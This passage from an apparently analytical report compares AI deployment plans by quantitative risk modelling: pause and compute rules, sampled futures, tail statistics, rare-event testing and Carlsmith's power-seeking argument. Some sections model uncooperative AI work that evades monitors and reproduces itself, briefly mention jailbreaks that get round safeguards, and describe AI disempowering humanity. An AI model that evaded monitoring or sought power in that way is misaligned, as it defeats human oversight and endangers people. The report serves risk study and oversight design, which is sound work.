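Gan doesn't assign probabilities to these productivities, so his results don't include a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose the central value has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. With rescaled hazards, the ceiling raises the average probability of catastrophe from 75 to 76.4 percent. With fixed hazards but the same rule and productivities, the ceiling lowers it from 85.4 to 78.9 percent.

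Rescaling implicitly assumes that weak safety research always comes with less dangerous models. An analyst who thinks the two are unrelated would naturally keep the hazards fixed. But the average danger at full speed is then 85.4 percent, which contradicts the 75 percent the analyst started from. One solution is to scale the hazards once, so that the danger at full speed averages 75 percent across all the draws, and then use the same hazards in every draw.

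Fixed hazards also obscure how much the floors and the early pause matter when safety research is useless. The chance of survival at full speed is then 0.41 percent. The floors cut it to less than half, 0.17 percent, and the pause more than doubles it, to 0.87 percent. These effects look small as changes in the chance of catastrophe, which is 99.6 percent at full speed, because the floors add only 0.24 points and the pause removes only 0.46.

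### Settings held fixed and settings retuned

Gan tests the rules under different conditions in two exercises, and only the first keeps the plan fixed. In that exercise, each rule keeps the settings that cause a year's delay at the central productivity, while productivity varies from a tenth to twice that value. At a quarter of the central productivity, with rescaled hazards, the compute floors lower the probability of catastrophe by 15.3 points and the pause with safety research lowers it by 20.5, while the ceiling raises it by 20.1. The floors raise the probability only when safety research is extremely weak. At a hundredth of the central productivity, they raise it from 75 to 79.6 percent.

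In the other exercise, Gan tests ten versions of how safety research and danger work. For each version, he adjusts the rules so that they again cause a year's delay, except for the safety floor, which causes none. He also moves each pause to its best starting date. In some versions, safety research is more or less productive throughout. In others, it improves as AI does, benefits from growing compute, loses half its value as models get stronger, or accidentally speeds up capability research. In two versions, danger continues after the takeoff period.

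Across the ten versions, the compute floors lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and the pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The effect of the ceiling ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and the effect of the lag ranges from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. The ceiling does best when safety research benefits from growing compute, because the company then slows down in the late months, when that research is most productive.

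A company that doesn't know which version is true can't retune its rule this way, so these ranges don't show how a committed plan would perform. Retuning usually makes little difference for the compute floors, since their dates don't depend on safety productivity, but it makes a large difference for the ceiling. At half the central productivity, the original ceiling raises the probability by 6.6 points with 25 months of delay, while the retuned one raises it by 20.8 points with 12 months of delay.

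Knowing the true productivity makes the result worse here because Gan adjusts the ceiling to limit the delay, not to minimise the danger.

### A fixed schedule that keeps to the ceiling

A company can also keep to a ceiling without adjusting its speed to the measured hazard. In the schedule Gan calls learn-then-replay, the company puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, then follows the original 18-month path a year late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, this takes an eighth of the company's compute instead of half, and the company puts the rest into safety research.

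The dates are certain, and the hazard stays below the ceiling if productivity is at least 69 percent of the central value. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent when productivity is at that 69 percent threshold and 2 percent when it is at the central value. Gan doesn't know whether any rule could meet both the ceiling and the delay limit when productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the central value.

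This level of safety requires customers to wait 30 months before they receive anything, and they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the central value, 7.5 months of initial safety research would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent over five years, but the probability of catastrophe would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent.

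The schedule relies on early safety research protecting much stronger models. If half of the knowledge from that research becomes useless as models improve, the schedule needs productivity about 7 percent above the central value.

Because the AI Futures Project's 75 percent is at the high end of published estimates, Gan repeated the calculation with full-speed probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent. If the ceiling falls in proportion to the danger, the 57 and 69 percent thresholds don't change. At 5 percent, the ceiling would be 0.0018 a month, which assessors would find much harder to check.

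### A lead that shrinks during a pause

The 12-month limit on delay represents a rival that this model leaves out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country, which starts six months behind the leader. At first, the second country gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the second country has less and less left to learn, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

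If both countries agree to pause, their compute keeps growing, and a country that cheats can use it. The time the second country would need to catch up secretly therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

This is a problem for agreements with dates set far in advance. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In Gan's example, enough monitoring is worth the cost to both countries only until month 18.9 of a pause. Halving the cost extends this to month 31.8, still about half of Plan A's five years. These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains from cooperating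 or winning, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how long a real agreement would last.

A ceiling or a lag that lowers the danger from the leader's own AI raises the total danger if the second country keeps racing, because both rules slow the leader late, when its rival can catch up at high capability. The benefit of a mutual pause depends on how the danger ends. If the first country to finish removes the danger from both, a two-year pause with safety research leaves a 7 percent probability of catastrophe. If the danger lasts until the second country also finishes, the probability is 79 percent, compared with 80 percent for an unrestricted race.

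### EleutherAI's sampled futures

EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, samples many unknowns at once in its simulation of the AI labour that builds the next generation of AI. It divides this labour into cooperative work, which helps people oversee later systems, and uncooperative work, which makes those systems harder to oversee. Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative work also reproduces itself unless monitors find it and developers fix it. The policy stays fixed throughout at roughly today's level of safety effort, so each run tests one plan.

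Seven quantities vary between draws.

| Quantity | Central value | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI's work | 6.2% | 0.6% to 22% in 82 percent of draws, 22% to 95% in the rest |
| Leakage from human work | 6.2% | 4.5% to 8.5% |
| Productivity of evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | 0.73 to 5.48 |
| Reproduction of uncooperative AI relative to cooperative AI | 1 | 0.85 to 1.35 |
| Share of misbehaviour detected now | 50% | 30% to 90% |
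| Share detected in the long run | 50% | 5% to 95% |
| AI's skill at monitoring relative to people's | 1 | 1/3 to 3 |

EleutherAI samples these independently, then discards any set in which the detected share is now changing by more than 10 percentage points a year. Most of the ranges rest on weak evidence. For instance, EleutherAI had no strong reason to choose 2 over 10 for the advantage of evasion.

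The paper calls a future high-risk if uncooperative work ends up above 10 percent of AI labour, a threshold it describes as somewhat arbitrary. With every input at its central value, the share starts at 5 percent and settles near 25 percent. A single run with those values would therefore predict a high-risk future, but 35 percent of the sampled futures stay below the threshold.

A chart of 260 draws shows bands that contain the middle 85 percent of paths. EleutherAI calculates separate bands for futures that end above the line and those that end below it. The bands show what failure and success look like, but not how likely either is.

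The draws also show how well a gate based on observed misbehaviour might work. Suppose developers check for misbehaviour when AI contributes as much to AI research as people do. The chance of staying below the 10 percent line, which is 35 percent overall, rises to 60 percent if they find no more misbehaviour than today and falls to 29 percent if they find more. These figures imply that only about a fifth of futures would pass the test. Two fifths of those would still end badly, and the test would hold back about two thirds of the futures that end well. The test is more accurate if developers wait until AI contributes five times as much as people, when the chance is 79 percent for futures that pass and 22 percent for those that fail, but some futures have already gone wrong by then.

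EleutherAI's draws keep each rate constant for the whole run. When EleutherAI let leakage and reproduction fluctuate over time, the share of futures below the line fell from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, depending on the size and type of the fluctuations. Temporary advantages for uncooperative AI can do lasting damage that temporary disadvantages don't make up for.

EleutherAI also looked for changes that would bring the central run below the line. Developers would need to do about three times as much monitoring or fix known problems about six times as fast. It reports these results for the central values only. To judge tripled monitoring as a plan, an analyst would have to run it on all the draws and see how far the 35 percent rises.

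### What happens when capability growth varies

Neither model samples the speed of capability growth. Sampling it would make almost no difference in EleutherAI's model, which measures time by growth in AI labour instead of in months. EleutherAI assumes that faster growth speeds up cooperative work, uncooperative work, monitoring and evasion by the same factor. That factor cancels out, so faster growth leads to the same futures sooner.

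Growth still affects the simulations through the speed at which developers fix known problems. In Anthropic's audits, known misbehaviour has halved about every four months. EleutherAI converts this into a fix rate of 1.27 on the model's clock by assuming that AI labour doubles every five months. Its range for that doubling time is three to seven months, which would give fix rates of roughly 0.8 to 1.8. All the draws use 1.27, but the difference could be important because a lower fix rate lets uncooperative AI take over completely in the central run.

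In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, so faster growth leaves less time for it. He mainly tests slower growth with a 36-month takeoff period, refitting the danger to 75 percent and the safety productivity to the 40 percent target, then resetting the rules. The floors now raise the probability of catastrophe by 1.7 percentage points instead of 5.4 if safety research achieves nothing, and the lag raises it by 14.5 points instead of 16.8. The early pause lowers it by 2.3 points instead of 4.7. At half the central productivity, the ceiling lowers it by 0.3 points instead of raising it by 6.6.

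Gan also considers slower compute growth, but only in a formula for the extra productivity learn-then-replay needs above the theoretical minimum when all hazard is state hazard. It needs 3.3 percent more if compute doubles every six months and 10.6 percent more if it doubles every two years. He didn't rerun the six rules with slower compute growth or simulate a takeoff period shorter than 18 months, although he cites AI Futures Project forecasts with medians as short as nine months.

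His equations can also show how a fixed pause would perform under different growth rates. In the following calculation, which isn't in his paper, the company moves through every level of capability at the original speed, twice that speed or half that speed. Hazards and monthly safety productivity stay at their central values. The company moves its research compute to safety during a 12-month pause, then continues through each level at the speed it would have had without the pause. The probabilities of the growth rates are invented.

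| Takeoff period without a pause | Probability | Catastrophe probability with no pause | Pause from the start | Pause from month 10 | Pause at the capability expected in month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1/4 | 87% | 21% | 87% | 32% |
| 18 months | 1/2 | 75% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| 36 months | 1/4 | 43% | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| Average | | 70% | 14% | 37% | 25% |

With fast growth, a pause planned for month 10 never happens because the takeoff period ends in month 9. Tying the pause to capability instead of a date avoids this and lowers the average from 37 to 25 percent.

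Pausing at the start does best here, but only because early safety research keeps its full value. If research productivity triples as AI improves, and half of the earlier knowledge is lost, Gan finds that the best time to start a 12-month pause in an 18-month takeoff period is month 9.2. A company that wrote that date into its plan would never pause if the takeoff period lasted only nine months.

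## How rare, severe outcomes are represented

In the three-stage example, full release in the third year leads to catastrophe with an average probability of 8.4 percent. The quarter of draws with the fastest growth account for 71 percent of that average. The example's fastest case is a doubling every four months, but METR's trend since 2024 is a doubling every 89 days, so an analyst would want to see how the average changes when faster growth is included.

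Suppose the developer moves 5 percentage points of probability from a 4-month doubling time to a 3-month one. At the faster rate, capability is already 256 when the last stage opens, and the probability of catastrophe is 81.8 percent. How much the overall result appears to change depends on how the analyst summarises it.

### Summaries of a tail

A quantile is the value that a given share of the draws does not exceed. The median, for example, is the 50 percent quantile. Banks and insurers call a high quantile of their losses the value at risk, so losses are at or below the 95 percent value at risk in at least 95 percent of cases. An analyst can also choose a level of danger and report the share of draws above it. The expected shortfall is the average over the worst few percent of draws.

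| Catastrophe probability under full release | Original draws | With 5 points moved to 3-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 95 percent value at risk | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Share of draws above 10 percent | 25% | 25% |
| Share of draws above 50 percent | 0% | 5% |
| Mean | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5 percent | 23.8% | 81.8% |

The median and the value at risk don't change. Perrier notes that critics fault value at risk for ignoring the shape of the distribution beyond the chosen level, and here all the change lies beyond that level. The share of draws above a threshold reflects the new cases only if the threshold is between 23.8 and 81.8 percent, and it doesn't measure how far above the threshold they are.

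Expected shortfall responds strongly, but it depends on the share of draws chosen. It is 52.8 percent over the worst 10 percent of the new draws and 35.4 percent over the worst quarter. It is also an average, so it doesn't show how danger varies within the tail. An expected shortfall of 20 percent could mean a 20 percent danger in every bad draw, or certain disaster in a fifth of them and no danger in the rest.

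Expected shortfall also depends on which outcome the computer records. The table uses the probability of catastrophe in each draw, so its tail consists of fast growth rates. If the computer instead recorded each catastrophe as a yes or a no, the tail would also include bad luck. Under the original draws, catastrophes would then fill the worst 5 percent, and the expected shortfall would be 100 percent. For the plan that stays at 40 percent use, it would be 78 percent. The two plans are unchanged, so a report of expected shortfall is hard to interpret unless it states which outcome it averages.

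A developer who cares only about whether a catastrophe happens could choose between plans using the mean alone. The tail measures would still help by showing which draws the mean depends on. Moving the 5 points raises the extra danger of full release, compared with staying at 40 percent, from 4.5 to 5.4 percentage points. If full release is worth 3 points, as in the original example, staying at 40 percent remains the better plan. If it is worth 5 points, the better plan changes from full release to staying at 40 percent, because of draws that the median and the value at risk leave out.

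### Sampling rare events

An event with a probability of 0.1 percent occurs about 10 times in 10,000 draws. That count varies by about 3 by chance, a relative error of about 32 percent. With only 1,000 draws, the event has a 37 percent chance of never appearing. Reducing the relative error to 10 percent takes about 100,000 draws, or about 100 million for an event with a probability of one in a million.

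Importance sampling gets more information from the same number of draws. The analyst samples the dangerous region more often than its true probability implies, then gives each result from it a smaller weight to compensate. The weight is the draw's true probability divided by its probability under the sampling scheme.

Suppose a disaster requires growth in the fastest 1 percent of the distribution and, within that 1 percent, a dangerous kind of model that occurs one time in ten. Ordinary sampling produces about 10 such cases in 10,000 draws. If the analyst takes half the draws from the fastest 1 percent, there are about 500 cases, each given a weight of 0.02 to correct for the oversampling. The estimated probability of disaster is still 0.1 percent on average, but its relative error falls from 32 percent to about 4 percent.

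Importance sampling works only if the analyst knows which scenarios can lead to disaster. If disasters can also happen in scenarios that the computer samples too rarely, an occasional draw from those scenarios will carry a very large weight. The estimate can look stable for a long time and then jump when such a draw appears.

Another method, multilevel splitting, divides the path to a rare outcome into intermediate states. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how the analyst estimates the probability of getting from each state to the next and multiplies the results. If an outcome requires four steps that each have a one in ten chance, its probability is one in 10,000, but a few hundred runs from each step are enough to estimate it.

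None of these methods can correct a badly chosen input distribution. The original example contains no draws with a 3-month doubling time, so a billion draws would still give an average of 8.4 percent, with a smaller standard error. The standard error measures only how precisely the simulation averages the distribution it was given. With 10,000 draws it was 0.09 points, whereas moving 5 points of probability changed the average by 2.9 points, more than 30 times as much.

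For AI, Perrier suggests building uncertainty about the tail into the distribution itself. Most draws come from a distribution for a comparable older technology, such as the failure times of warehouse machinery. With a small probability, a draw instead comes from a distribution with a much heavier tail. Experts have to choose both that probability and how heavy the tail is, and can revise them as failures of real AI systems accumulate. This makes the experts' judgement explicit, but the result still depends on it.

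### What a clean test record is worth

Developers often use the absence of failures in testing as evidence that failures are rare. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be 0.3 percent, since a system with that rate would pass all 1,000 about one time in 20. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of any failure in a million uses is below 1 percent, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

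The same record therefore provides weaker evidence of safety as a plan widens access. A stage that increases use from 10 to 100 percent creates ten times as many opportunities for a rare failure in the same period, even if the model doesn't change.

For dangerous tasks with several steps, what we can infer from a record with no successes also depends on what the AI agent loses when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues examine a test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra models each made ten attempts at each of four milestones in a task, starting each milestone from a prepared state, and failed every time. At 97.5 percent confidence, these results are consistent with a success rate of about 8.8 percent at every milestone.

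If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which at that rate has a probability of about one in 16,600. The clean record then guarantees at most a 1 percent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. A computer-assisted proof raises this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same record guarantees the 1 percent limit for only 10 attempts. After 100 attempts, the chance of having finished is at most 0.6 percent if failures send the agent back to the beginning, but could be as high as 98 percent if it keeps its milestones.

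Even these guarantees depend on the agent never being more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared states, whatever happened in its earlier attempts. The tests do not check this assumption, which fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or if successes share a cause. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, has a 10 percent chance of working, and works either for a whole series of attempts or for none of them. The agent then has a 10 percent chance of passing two milestones, although multiplying the two success rates would give 1 percent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates from milestones can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

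Developers can learn more from tests by measuring how close each one came to a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a project led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would respond to each prompt with a particular harmful output. A prompt that the model almost always refuses might still have a one in a million chance of producing that output. The riskiest prompt in a large collection tends to be riskier than the riskiest in a small one, and the researchers found that the increase follows a regular pattern.

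In their method, the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 prompts causes a failure one time in 10⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 does so one time in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, so the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should cause a failure one time in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 one time in ten. Testing each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably produce no failures, even though the trend predicts them at a hundred times that scale.

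The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They extrapolated from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to as many as 90,000. The forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the ten riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

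A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a pass-or-fail record of the same size would usually have yielded no prediction. However, the method uses only ten data points for each fit and assumes that real users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. It also forecasts the behaviour of one fixed model, so a plan that keeps releasing stronger models would need a new forecast for each.

### A distribution for the date of an intelligence explosion

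Simulations can also mislead when the tail is so heavy that the average does not exist. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work out an example exactly. They start from the same feedback model of AI research as before and write ε for a − β, the margin by which AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Capability A then grows as

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + ε)

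If ε is positive, modeled capability becomes infinite at a definite date. A working paper by Chan and colleagues gives 0.39 as a central estimate of ε. With that value and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the date is 16.7 months away. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

Li and colleagues replace smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times. They assume that each improvement multiplies capability by a positive factor independent of the others, and that the waits between improvements follow an exponential distribution with a rate proportional to A^ε. They also assume that the exponent ε stays constant and that shortages of compute or data never slow progress.

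If every improvement raises capability by the same fraction h, each wait is on average q times as long as the one before, where q = (1 + h)^(−ε). For improvements that double capability, q is 0.76. The time until the explosion, measured in units of the current expected wait, is

T = E₀ + qE₁ + q²E₂ + …

where each E is an independent exponential random quantity with mean 1. Infinitely many waits can add up to a finite time because they keep shrinking. The probability that the explosion takes longer than t has an exact formula:

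P(T > t) = C₀e^(−t) − C₁e^(−t/q) + C₂e^(−t/q²) − …

C₀ is 1 / [(1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)…], with infinitely many factors. Each later coefficient is C_k = C₀ × q^(k(k+1)/2) / [(1 − q)(1 − q²)…(1 − q^k)]. The mean of T is 1/(1 − q) and its variance is 1/(1 − q²).

| Effect of each improvement on capability | Mean time to explosion | 5 to 95 percent range | Probability within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
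| +1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| +10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubles | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14.0% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 19.6% |

No simulation could have found the probability in the first row, so an exact formula is valuable. But the probability is only as reliable as the assumed size of the improvements. Raising that size from 1 to 10 percent multiplies the probability by more than ten billion, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the data directly corresponds to the size. They present the dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

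When the model's parameters are known, uncertainty about the time remaining shrinks only in proportion to that time, so the relative error never improves. If each improvement is a doubling, a response that takes 12 months must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time. In this calibration, the expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so even a response begun immediately would be too late to meet that requirement.

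A gate that waits for clear evidence of acceleration may also respond too late. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and how fast it would accelerate. To tell acceleration from steady growth with an error rate of at most 5 percent, the observer needs nine doublings, which take 17.3 months on average and leave a mean of 1.7 months before the explosion. If improvements come in steps of 1 percent instead of doublings, the observer can decide after 6.6 months, with about 10 months left.

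Now suppose ε is uncertain, with a probability distribution that includes values just above zero. The expected wait is roughly 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate, so it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If the distribution is roughly flat near zero, values of ε between 0.005 and 0.01 are half as probable as values between 0.01 and 0.02, but their waits are twice as long, so the two ranges contribute about equally to the mean. Each further halving of the range adds about the same amount, and the range can be halved forever. The mean waiting time is therefore infinite, even though an explosion is certain for every positive ε.

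Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution based on a published range for the strength of the feedback. It gives a 74 percent probability that ε is positive. When ε is positive, the median wait is 17.3 months, 15 percent of waits exceed five years, and 7.4 percent exceed ten years. In those cases, the probability of waiting longer than t months is about 8.67/t when t is very large.

A Monte Carlo simulation of these waits would always give a finite average, because any finite set of draws has one. But each tenfold increase in the number of draws would tend to add about 20 months to that average. The infinite mean is not reassuring, because half of the explosions still happen within 17.3 months.

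The explosion also depends on an idealised equation. Li and colleagues show that in a model where research benefits from each improvement only after a fixed delay, however short, capability still grows extremely fast but stays finite at every date. By contrast, diverting a constant share of research effort to safety only postpones the explosion.

### Weitzman's theorem and its critics

Some rare, extreme outcomes, such as a long wait, are harmless. Martin Weitzman argued that the possibility of rare, extremely harmful outcomes can dominate an entire economic analysis. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) starts from the premise that people have to use a limited number of observations to estimate how widely outcomes vary.

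Suppose the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed with an unknown spread. Allowing for error in the estimated spread turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails. With ten observations, an outcome at least five estimated standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about 3 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10 million for the normal distribution. More observations thin the tail, but it always stays fatter than the normal distribution's because disasters are too rare to provide much evidence about how often they occur.

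An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. With a typical degree of risk aversion, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The probability of Weitzman's disasters falls as a power of their size (measured by the logarithm of consumption), while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially with that size. The rise in value eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Society would then give up almost anything today to secure a little consumption in the future.

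Weitzman kept the expected value finite by putting a floor under consumption, below which civilisation dies, and tying it to the value people place on avoiding that outcome. If that value is 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 percent. His "dismal theorem" states that the expected value grows without limit as the value placed on survival does. He expected critics to cut off the tail or cap the losses, and argued that their result would still be a large number that depended on where they put the cutoff or cap. He thought a Monte Carlo simulation had to go very deep into the tail to be credible.

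Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on strong assumptions, including that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, but real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is expensive enough.

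The theorem also requires a very fat tail. Nordhaus used a simpler model in which the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to consumption raised to the power k. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then infinite only if risk aversion is at least k + 1. From falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated k at about 4.2, and at about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. If k is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. This evidence is weakest for the extreme losses on which the theorem depends, because the estimate of k drops for the worst cases and the data include no collapse of the whole world economy.

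Nordhaus also argued that physical evidence can limit the tail. Weitzman had assumed a 1 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C, while stressing how crude the figure was. Nordhaus used Antarctic ice cores to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C. A firm limit removes the infinity but doesn't fully answer Weitzman, who had also pointed out that nobody knows how much damage such warming would do.

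His most useful objection for assessing deployment plans is that the theorem does not include policy choices. If no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes give no reason to prefer one plan to another. For example, a danger from competitors that is equally large under every release schedule gives no reason to choose one schedule over another.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus accepted that tail events are sometimes extremely important. They still disagreed, largely about whether analysts using ordinary cost-benefit analysis should have to prove that they have not missed a tail risk that would change their conclusion.

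### Unlimited losses and limited probabilities

Nordhaus proposed testing this by repeating the calculation with increasingly rare events included and checking whether the answer settles. For a building code, this would mean planning for the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then in a thousand, then in ten thousand. Rare events matter if the answer keeps changing for a while, but ordinary analysis breaks down only if the answer never settles.

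The next table applies the test to full release in the three-stage example. In the last row, another half percentage point of probability shifts from a 3-month to a 2-month doubling time.

| Fastest growth included | Mean capability after three years | Mean catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4-month doubling | 162 | 8.4% |
| 3-month doubling, probability 5% | 341 | 11.3% |
| 2-month doubling, probability 0.5% | 1,631 | 11.4% |

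Mean capability keeps rising, and still faster growth could raise it without limit. The mean probability of catastrophe barely changes in the last step, because the probability was already 81.8 percent in the affected draws and cannot exceed 100 percent. Shifting half a percentage point of probability between growth rates can never raise that mean by more than half a percentage point. Weitzman's infinity therefore cannot arise from the catastrophe probability itself, however wrong the analyst is about the fastest growth rates.

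If the analyst assigns every catastrophe the same finite loss, the expected loss also has a limit. But if losses range from those of a costly cyberattack to those of human extinction, and the analyst gives their distribution a fat tail, the expected loss can again depend almost entirely on a few extreme draws, or fail to exist.

Using a single fixed loss does not fully solve Weitzman's problem, because somebody still has to choose the size of that loss. If the developer decides that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as it had thought, the benefits of full release fall from 3 points to 0.3, which is too little to justify full release at any growth rate in the example.

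## Uncertainty about the model itself

Every draw in the three-stage example uses the same hazard formula, which assumes that danger is proportional to capability. Sampling the growth rate and the formula's constant, however widely, does not test that assumption.

Suppose instead that all the danger is step hazard, which comes from each doubling of capability. In this step model, each doubling adds a cumulative hazard of 0.0153 × use, however strong the system already is. If capability doubles every six months, each stage contains two doublings, and the total is 0.0153 × (0.2 + 0.8 + 2) = 0.046. The original formula, or state model, gives the same total at this growth rate, but the two models give different totals at other rates.

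| Doubling time | Probability | Catastrophe probability, state model | Catastrophe probability, step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1/4 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 6 months | 1/2 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 months | 1/4 | 23.8% | 6.7% |
| Average | | 8.4% | 4.5% |

In the step model, only the number of doublings matters, and fast growth raises it from six to nine. In the state model, fast growth makes the system eight times as capable at the end of the plan, so the danger is much greater.

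Changing the formula nearly halves the average of 8.3 percent. Sampling the constant in the state model would not reveal this, because varying the constant by half in either direction, independently of growth, leaves the average at 8.3 percent.

The choice of formula also changes which plan is better. Compared with staying at 40 percent use, full release in the third year raises the average probability of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points in the state model and 1.8 points in the step model. If the benefit of full release is worth 3 points, the result is a net average loss of 1.5 points in the state model and a net average gain of 1.2 points in the step model. In the step model, full release is the better choice at all three growth rates.

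An analyst who fits both models to an expert's estimate of 4.5 percent for the central case has no reason to prefer either. Experience would help very little. If capability doubles every six months and the analyst starts with equal confidence in the two models, two years without a catastrophe raise the probability of the state model from 50 to 50.3 percent. Smaller incidents might be more informative, because the first year is about twelve times as dangerous under the step model as under the state model, but the analyst would need to know how such incidents relate to catastrophes.

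### Carlsmith's argument with distributions

Forecasters can respond to this kind of doubt by putting a probability distribution on the probability of catastrophe itself. They have done this with an argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. He divided the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps: people become able to build AI that can plan and act strategically; they have strong incentives to do so; making it safe turns out to be much harder than making it attractive to use; some of these systems seek power in harmful ways; they gain enough of it to disempower humanity permanently; and this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied them to get about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to about 10 percent.

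In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates surveyed 42 people about a version of this argument that assumes advanced AI will be invented. Their average answers for the six steps ranged from 57 to 97 percent, and multiplying the averages gives an 18.7 percent risk of catastrophe.

Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers. About half of the forecasts were below 3 percent, while about 5 percent were at 50 percent or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6 percent, which Bates presented as the community's best estimate of the risk.

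The forecasts are lopsided because a single low answer pulls the product down, and high answers to the other questions can't make up for it. If four steps each have a probability of 60 percent and a fifth has 10 percent, the product is about 1 percent, and adding a sixth step at 100 percent doesn't raise it. Bates is right about this mechanism, but that doesn't mean the probability of catastrophe is 1.6 percent.

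Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 40 percent. The geometric mean is 2 percent. But 1,000 cases like this would produce about 200 catastrophes, so the probability of catastrophe in each is the ordinary average, 20 percent. When the computer picks each answer independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Bates's simulation therefore still implies a risk of about 18.7 percent.

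The geometric mean is also very sensitive to how respondents state small probabilities. Bates changed answers of 0 percent to 1 percent because a single zero would have made some of the products zero. If one of the 42 respondents changed one answer from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the geometric mean would fall by about a tenth, while the ordinary average would fall by less than a thousandth of its value.

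Other modellers got a similar result by replacing Carlsmith's own six estimates with probability distributions. As they widened the distributions, the median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the mean hardly changed.

More uncertainty about each step in a risk argument can lower or raise the median risk, depending on whether the argument lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen or what must go right to avoid one. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and each has a probability of either 40 or 100 percent, with equal chances. The mean risk is 11.8 percent and the median is 6.4 percent. If avoiding a catastrophe instead requires six things to go right, with the same probabilities, the mean risk is 88.2 percent and the median is 93.6 percent. In both cases, more uncertainty doesn't change the mean as long as the average probability of each step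 stays the same.

Picking the answers independently is a more serious problem, because it can also change the mean. Suppose half the respondents give 90 percent for each of two steps, and the other half give 10 percent for each. Mixing their answers at random gives an average risk of 25 percent, while keeping each person's answers together gives 41 percent. Making each probability conditional on the earlier steps doesn't solve this, because it accounts for how the events depend on one another but not for the fact that the same people tend to give high estimates throughout.

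Bates's survey hints at this pattern. When he asked people directly for the overall risk, their answers averaged 23.2 percent, compared with the 18.7 percent obtained from the separate steps. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. This is weak evidence, because people might give higher answers to direct questions for other reasons.

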